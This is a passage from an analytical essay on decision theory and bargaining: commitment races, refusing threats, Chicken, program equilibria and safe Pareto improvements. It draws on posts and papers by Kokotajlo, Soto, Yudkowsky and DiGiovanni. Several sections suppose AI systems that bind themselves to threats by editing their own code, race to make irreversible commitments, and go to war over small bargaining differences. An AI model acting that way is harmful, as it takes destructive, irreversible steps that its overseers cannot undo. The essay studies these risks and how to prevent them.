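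*Problematic Problems for TDT*, an older post about timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, raises a similar difficulty. One of its examples is openly unfair, since the predictor leaves box B empty if the agent follows that theory. The post then argues that the theory does worse than CDT even in some problems where the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes. In the discussion, someone described a version that can be set up against any theory. A predictor simulates a follower of the theory choosing one of ten boxes, and puts a prize in the box that the simulation is least likely to take. A real follower has at most a 10 per cent chance of getting the prize, while anyone else who can work out what the simulation would do gets it every time.

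Unfair problems can also arise without anyone designing them. Another commenter mentioned FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. FairBot therefore defects against a program that would have cooperated but is too complicated for FairBot to prove anything about.

### Doing well against the opponents one expects

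The proof shows that no decision theory does best against every opponent. It doesn't show that any particular theory is better than LDT overall, and King still suspects that LDT is the best so far. The post suggests that one response would be to stop equating rationality with winning and define it as following LDT. But a CDT agent could likewise define it as following CDT.

It seems better to ask how an agent does on average against the opponents she is likely to meet. Suppose she can't tell her opponents apart, and each is either a $9 rock or a player who names $5. She does better on average by naming $5 than $1 if fewer than 80 per cent of them are rocks. But she then needs an estimate of that percentage, and the aim of winning doesn't supply one. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) make this point about rationality in general, arguing that "winning" gives very little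 guidance without principles that don't themselves rest on what wins, such as treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them, or preferring simpler hypotheses. Two agents who both aim to win, and who have seen the same opponents, can therefore disagree about whether to name $1 or $5.

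## When both sides refuse to adapt

The argument for refusing threats assumes that the threatener predicts his target's response and leaves her alone if she would refuse. He adjusts to her policy while she ignores his. But he can reason the same way. If people knew that he would threaten them whatever their policies were, refusing would gain them nothing and they would do best to yield. So he has the same reason to ignore refusals as she has to ignore threats. Each gains by committing to ignore the other's policy if the other will give in, but if both commit, he carries out the threat and both are worse off.

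This symmetry objection is especially awkward for LDT. An LDT agent chooses her policy partly for its effect on those who predict it. When two such agents meet, the theory does not specify which should adjust to the other.

### Choosing as if one moved first

The worry is older than LDT. Game theorists often assume that a rational player expects her opponent to have foreseen whatever she finally chooses. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that this assumption leads to an absurd rule: each player rates a strategy by how well it would do if the opponent foresaw it and made his best response. Both players would then choose as if they moved first. In Chicken, going straight gets 5 if the other driver responds by swerving, and swerving gets −1 if the other driver responds by going straight, so both go straight. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) agreed that the rule is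 foolish but denied that it follows from the assumption.

Gibbard pointed out that the usual requirement is only that a strategy do at least as well as any alternative against the best reply to that strategy. Going straight meets it, because against a driver who swerves, going straight yields 5 and swerving yields 0. Swerving also meets it, because against a driver who goes straight, swerving yields −1 and going straight yields −100. The requirement therefore doesn't require both drivers to go straight, but it also doesn't determine which one should swerve.

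Gibbard thought the absurd rule came from confusing two claims. A driver can reasonably believe that if she is in fact going to go straight, her opponent expects it, since both of them can work out what is rational. But she can't infer that if she were to go straight, he would have expected it. If the rational choice is to swerve, he expects her to swerve, and going straight would surprise him. Gibbard compares her to someone slow but reliable at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a form. If she ends up marking $130, she can be confident that the total is $130. But it would be wishful thinking to mark $130 for that reason, because the total is $125 whatever she marks.

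A defender of LDT would reply that an opponent with an accurate model of her differs from a sum, and that the second claim is true of the opponent, because if she went straight, the model would have gone straight too. That may be right when only one driver predicts, but in Chicken each driver wants the other to predict and adjust.

Gibbard's paper also has an example of two players who both want to adjust to each other. In the Ghanaian game ampeh, two girls clap and then jump on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. If two robots played it and each could predict the other in time by reading its program, the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match. Both can't happen, so at least one robot must fail. Full information about each other therefore doesn't guarantee that both players can predict and adjust to each other,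 as LDT agents are supposed to do with everyone else.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described what might happen when "consequentialists" can bind themselves to a course of action. By "consequentialists" he meant agents who care only about the expected consequences of their choices, not about how they came to face those choices. He called them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation would suffer too much. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

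An agent is "first" here, regardless of clock time, if it commits before it learns what the other has committed to, and the other then learns of its commitment and adjusts. Schelling's buyer and seller made incompatible offers because the post was slow. Kokotajlo's agents might be able to find out about each other at once, but have a reason not to. Even thinking carefully about an opponent is risky, because an agent may work out that the opponent will stand firm and then feel obliged to give way. So each has an incentive to commit while it still knows very little, although both would gain if they learned more before committing.

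In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing $100. The first system's utility is proportional to the money it gets, and the second's is proportional to the square root of its money. The Nash solution gives the first system $66.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it $61.80. If each insists on the solution that favours it, they go to war over a difference of less than $5 because each thinks it is refusing a threat.

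Kokotajlo considered the objection that people rarely make serious threats or fight destructive wars over them. He replied that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, could more easily prove that it had done so, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat. Kokotajlo himself once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to make any binding commitment.

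### Two updateless drivers

Updatelessness could reduce this haste, because an agent who can always do what it would have been best to commit to has no need to commit early. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that it could prevent some bad commitments, such as those an agent makes because it hasn't yet thought of some impartial way to divide the goods. Learning about that method wouldn't have weakened the agent's position. But learning what its opponent demands might weaken it, and updatelessness gives the agent no reason to start acting on that information.

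If a driver's policy is to swerve whenever her opponent has thrown away his steering wheel, he gains by throwing it away. She can prevent this by making her choice independent of whether he has done so. If he does the same, neither responds to anything the other has done, and they are back in the original game, choosing simultaneously based on their priors. With the payoffs used for Chicken so far, going straight is better for her if she is more than 99/104 (about 95 per cent) sure that he will swerve. If she is 97 per cent sure, she expects 1.85 from going straight and −0.03 from swerving. If both drivers are 97 per cent sure that the other will swerve, both go straight and get −100.

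Each driver has misjudged the other, but neither has made a mistake in reasoning from her prior to her policy. Exact copies would avoid the crash because each would know that the other would make the same choice. Drivers whose decisions aren't linked can't rely on this, and their priors may be inaccurate.

Adding the coin toss helps only a little. Suppose each driver can either stay open or commit to going straight regardless of what the other does. A driver who stays open agrees to a coin toss if possible and otherwise swerves.

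| | He stays open | He commits |
|---|---|---|
| She stays open | 2, 2 | −1, 5 |
| She commits | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

This is Chicken again, except that mutual restraint is now worth 2 instead of 0. Committing is better for her if she is more than 33/34 (about 97 per cent) sure that he will stay open. The prospect of a fair settlement therefore slightly raises the confidence she needs before committing, but a sufficiently confident driver still commits.

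Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that this trade-off is fundamental. The more an agent's choice depends on what she learns about her opponent, the better she can avoid a crash and the easier she is to exploit. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents needn't fear information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that describing updateless agents as scared to learn had been a simplification. The driver in Chicken can see her opponent's missing steering wheel, but she still has to choose her policy for responding to it from her prior, and drivers with different priors will choose different policies.

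One commenter suggested a compromise: agents ignore what they observe about the world when choosing a policy but take account of everything they work out by thinking. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by her own judgment, and races to commit before thinking would end sensibly. Soto doubted that everyone would distinguish observing from calculating in the same way. A more serious problem is that an opponent might break the rule and commit before thinking. The agent who thinks would then work out that he had done so and give in. The commenter was willing to accept some such losses.

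Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but doesn't get better at beating copies of itself. More intelligent bargainers can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Which effect would be larger is an open question.

### Would sensible agents race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get into commitment races. He would apply the yielding rule to an unfair demand no matter when the other person committed to it, so they would gain nothing by committing early. Yudkowsky had developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings would have to defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and he recommended the same doubt about commitment races.

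Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents who deserve to be called rational. He worried that people might build AI systems around CDT or ordinary game theory, or that a system might fall into a race early, before it knew better. Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and thought that everyone working on it had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn that into a decision theory, even one as informal as Dai's own first descriptions of UDT. Dai thought it just as plausible that agents would try to win these races as cleverly as they could, perhaps while also trading with one another. Yudkowsky accepted that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should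 have.

In his post, DiGiovanni uses "Fair Policy" to mean making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy prevents conflict if nearly everyone follows it, or if opponents adjust to it. An agent would expect nearly everyone to follow it only if she thought other capable agents decide as she does. But even two agents who accept the same decision theory can have different priors, notice different evidence about their opponents, and take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain differently if one has mostly met opponents who give in and the other has mostly met opponents who refuse.

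The agent with the Fair Policy doesn't adjust to her opponent because she doesn't want him to exploit her. She can't be very confident that he will adjust to her, because he could reason the same way.

DiGiovanni points out that the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma doesn't help much either. Players in that game usually want the same outcome, mutual cooperation, and need only a way to reach it, while players in Chicken and the Ultimatum Game want different outcomes.

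The yielding rule limits the losses when neither side adapts, because most deals still go through, but it works less well if the two sides disagree about what is fair. If an agent thinks she should get $6 out of $10 and her opponent also demands $6, she accepts with a probability just under 4/6, so about a third of their deals fail.

### What favours the refuser

Refusing differs from threatening in that two refusers who make no threats can coexist peacefully, while two drivers who always throw away their steering wheels crash. In the table, threateners throw away their wheels no matter who is coming. Refusers go straight at anyone who has done this, yielders swerve, and both accept the coin toss from everyone else. Each entry is the payoff of the player in that row.

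| Player | Against a threatener | Against a refuser | Against a yielder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener | −100 | −100 | 5 |
| Refuser | −100 | 2 | 2 |
| Yielder | −1 | 2 | 2 |

A threatener does better than a refuser only if there are more than 34 yielders for every refuser. The number of threateners doesn't affect this comparison, because threateners and refusers both crash into them. Refusing therefore has a real advantage over threatening, but yielders never do worse than refusers in this table, and they score 99 higher whenever they meet a threatener. An agent deciding between refusing and yielding still needs a reason to think that her refusal will make threats rarer, which the symmetry objection puts in doubt.

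Refusing also has less of an advantage over threatening when the threatener has little to lose. For a driver who gets −3 from a crash instead of −100, threatening is better than refusing once there are more than five yielders for every three refusers. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand and evolution tends to favour a taste for fairness. But he doesn't think anyone can be sure that AI systems with very different values would find aggression too risky. The table also assumes that two refusers agree on the coin toss, but the two systems that went to war over $4.87 were both refusers and disagreed about what to refuse.

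*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent has to commit before she examines her opponent's commitment, but she can put off examining it for as long as she likes. She can therefore think carefully and settle on a fair share before she looks. An opponent gains nothing by making himself unable to adapt, because she won't know about it until she has committed too.

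A few days later, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. The agent could add an exception to her policy and yield to anyone who became a rock without foreseeing the exception. This would save her from some crashes, and it couldn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it wouldn't apply to anyone who foresaw it. But if agents generally make this exception, becoming a rock benefits anyone who does it without knowing that it will.

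An LDT agent seems bound to accept the exception, because such a rock doesn't depend on her policy. She should swerve for it as she would for the man who threw away his steering wheel after watching a thousand ordinary motorists. Udell, a forum writer whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that a bot could beat a sophisticated agent this way only by accident, because it would have to modify itself before it understood why that was valuable. That seems true, but the sophisticated agent still loses, and haste makes such accidents more likely.

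A commenter on the April 2025 post defended refusal on different grounds. When someone turns himself into a rock, refusing the rock punishes his earlier decision to become one, even though the rock can no longer decide anything. If too many former bargainers hide among the natural rocks, people will become suspicious of all rocks and the disguise will stop working. The author found this model more convincing than the original one, but wondered how a refusal could influence someone too simple to predict it. A complicated mind may make its decisions with some simple rules that a simpler mind could imagine, but it is hard to say whether those rules would include the one that matters here.

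### Punishing rocks to deter imitators

Yudkowsky proposed that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because she can behave like one. He makes an exception for opponents who are willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a forum question, quotes this proposal and asks what happens when an opponent punishes rocks.

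Arbital discusses threats using the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player can launch an attack that leaves both with a payoff of −100. An extorter threatens to attack unless his opponent cooperates. If she does, he defects and gets 3, while she gets 0. Against a rock that always defects, the threat would be useless, so he would defect and both would get 1. The rock therefore does better than someone who gives in. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should be able to respond to offers, which can raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 2, but should be unable to respond to threats.

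The question describes an extorter who attacks rocks as well. He wants everyone to know that becoming a rock won't protect them, and he accepts an occasional nuclear attack to keep his other victims obedient. He is now the boulder to a victim who meets him, and she gets 0 if she cooperates and −100 if she does anything else.

Let r be the share of players who behave like rocks, and suppose that everyone else gives in. The extorter averages 3 − 103r. If he gave up extortion, he could cooperate with everyone except the rocks and average 2 − r. Extortion therefore gives him a higher average only if fewer than one player in 102 is a rock.

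In his comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky said that an agent who punishes others in this perverse way must lose by it. The extorter does lose 101 each time he attacks a rock instead of defecting against it, but he gains overall if his attacks lead enough other people to give in. If more than one player in 102 would refuse regardless, the policy loses him utility, and an extorter who could foresee this would have no reason to adopt it. If hardly anyone else would refuse, a player who follows Yudkowsky's advice gets −100 when she could have had 0.

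The extorter can't reliably tell targets that are unable to respond to threats from targets that have chosen not to. He can deter others from making that choice only if he sometimes carries out his threat against a target that never made it.

### Conditional commitments and delays

Agents might avoid these crashes if each could make its commitment depend on the other's. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is called a program equilibrium. One extra space in the code would make the test for identical code fail, but less brittle programs search for a proof that the other will cooperate, or simulate it. DiGiovanni notes that players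 don't need LDT for this. A CDT agent can also submit such a program, because its choice of program causally affects how the other program responds.

The method also works in Chicken, but it supports too many equilibria. Both drivers could submit a program that tosses a coin to decide who swerves if the other program is identical, and goes straight otherwise. Each would average 2, and neither could do better with a different program. Alternatively, one driver could submit a program that always goes straight, and the other could submit one that swerves for that program and goes straight against any other. The first driver then gets 5 and the second gets −1, and again neither can gain by switching. Programs that can read each other can enforce either arrangement, but the drivers still have to decide which one to use, and each has a reason to submit first and let the other adapt.

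A commenter on Soto's post proposed programs that first look for a joint plan both sides consider fair. If they can't find one, each program falls back on the yielding rule, using its own idea of fairness. Soto asked why holding to one's own idea of fairness should win over an opponent who might instead punish ideas of fairness too far from his own.

Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this decision on what the others have done. Two drivers who had both announced that they would go straight could then discover the clash in time. But the delay would create new races, a problem acknowledged in the proposal, since each driver would want to confirm while the other withdraws. The delay also wouldn't constrain an agent who commits outside the system.

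The April 2025 post suggests making commitments that fail gradually. Each side claims a share of a pie before seeing the other's claim. If the claims total more than 100 per cent, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it, plus half a percentage point for every point by which the destroying side falls short of its own claim. Two sides that both claim 51 per cent end up with 47 per cent each. If both claim d per cent, where d is more than 50, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent, so two claims of 60 per cent leave each side with 20 per cent, and claims of two-thirds leave nothing. The scheme limits the losses from small disagreements, but it requires both sides to adopt similar punishments before they know anything about each other.

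### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Even agents who can't agree on who should give way may be able to agree on making a conflict less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In April 2026, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* set out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for studying such agreements. Its motivating example is two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

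One kind of safe Pareto improvement replaces a real war with a simulated one. The two sides bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of the simulation. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

Another kind is a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new concern that matters to the successor slightly more than the agent's original goal. For example, someone who fears threats against her house could appoint a representative who cares slightly more about a worthless painting than about the house. A threatener would then do better to threaten the painting. The representative gives in as often as the owner would have for the house, so the threatener loses nothing, but if he carries out the threat, the owner loses only the painting.

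Suppose two drivers fit brakes that stop both cars just before they collide, and agree that each will then pay a fine, so that each gets −10 instead of −100. If each goes straight 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the brakes raise each driver's average payoff from −0.64 to 0.26, even though both swerve as often as before. A safe Pareto improvement therefore makes a wrong choice less harmful for an LDT agent, but she still has to work out when to swerve.

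But milder crashes make recklessness more attractive. With the brakes fitted, a driver would go straight if she were more than 64 per cent sure that the other would swerve, instead of 95 per cent. If both drivers responded by going straight 40 per cent of the time, each would average −0.64, the same as without the brakes. The drivers therefore need to commit to behaving as if a crash were still worth −100, and each must be able to check that the other is doing so.

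DiGiovanni describes three reasons why an agent might decline a safe Pareto improvement even though everyone would gain if all of them accepted it:

- Other participants might demand more once conflict is less costly.
- Agents who opt out might demand more from those who take part.
- The agents might want different safe Pareto improvements, and then they would have to bargain over which one to use.

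His 2023 post has an example of the first problem. Yudkowsky had suggested that two agents who disagree about fairness could make a series of offers, each slightly worse for both, until they find one that both accept. Suppose a system called Clippy expects another called Friendly to back down if the alternative is a costly fight. Clippy may refuse to use this procedure, because it would give Friendly less to fear from a disagreement, and Friendly might then ask for more.

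To prevent this, an agent could promise that her demands will be the same whether or not the other side takes part. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. Some researchers want a stronger condition, under which she also demands what she would have demanded if she had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent who demands 60 per cent from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 per cent with that knowledge, meets the first condition but not the second. It isn't yet clear whether agents need the stronger condition.

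A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, which the agenda summarises, gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to accept the same safe Pareto improvement. Under that agreement, no agent is worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded, so two systems that demand 60 per cent would each get at least 40. In Chicken, neither driver would get less than −1. A driver who considered only these new payoffs would have no reason to swerve, so the agreement depends heavily on the promise not to become more aggressive.

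The paper's result also relies on strong assumptions. Agents commit simultaneously, and each can verify what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose. They must also expect that opponents who opt out won't punish them for taking part. The argument for this last assumption is that an agent can offer the milder outcome only to opponents who don't treat participants more harshly, so harsher opponents would lose the offer. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this may fail if opponents respond only to whether someone uses safe Pareto improvements at all. He also says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the milder outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

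The Center on Long-Term Risk has continued to work on these problems. Its *Research* page lists a 2026 post on obstacles to accepting safe Pareto improvements. One obstacle is that taking part, or declining to, may signal how aggressive an agent is. Another 2026 post criticises the common assumption that bargainers will play an equilibrium, and recommends studying what they might reasonably believe about each other instead. Assuming an equilibrium with accurate beliefs rules out the crash between the two drivers who were each 97 per cent sure that the other would swerve.

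DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he thinks that they or their developers could rule out the option by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. Asked in the comments on the 2023 post why people shouldn't leave all this to future AI systems, DiGiovanni answered that early systems might get into commitment races before they were any better at thinking about them than human specialists.

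Timing may also be a problem for the remedy. According to the agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent who fixes her demands first doesn't yet care about the surrogate goal, so she has nothing to lose from threats against it and less reason to keep her demands moderate. Opponents would then have reason to suspect her demands were too high.
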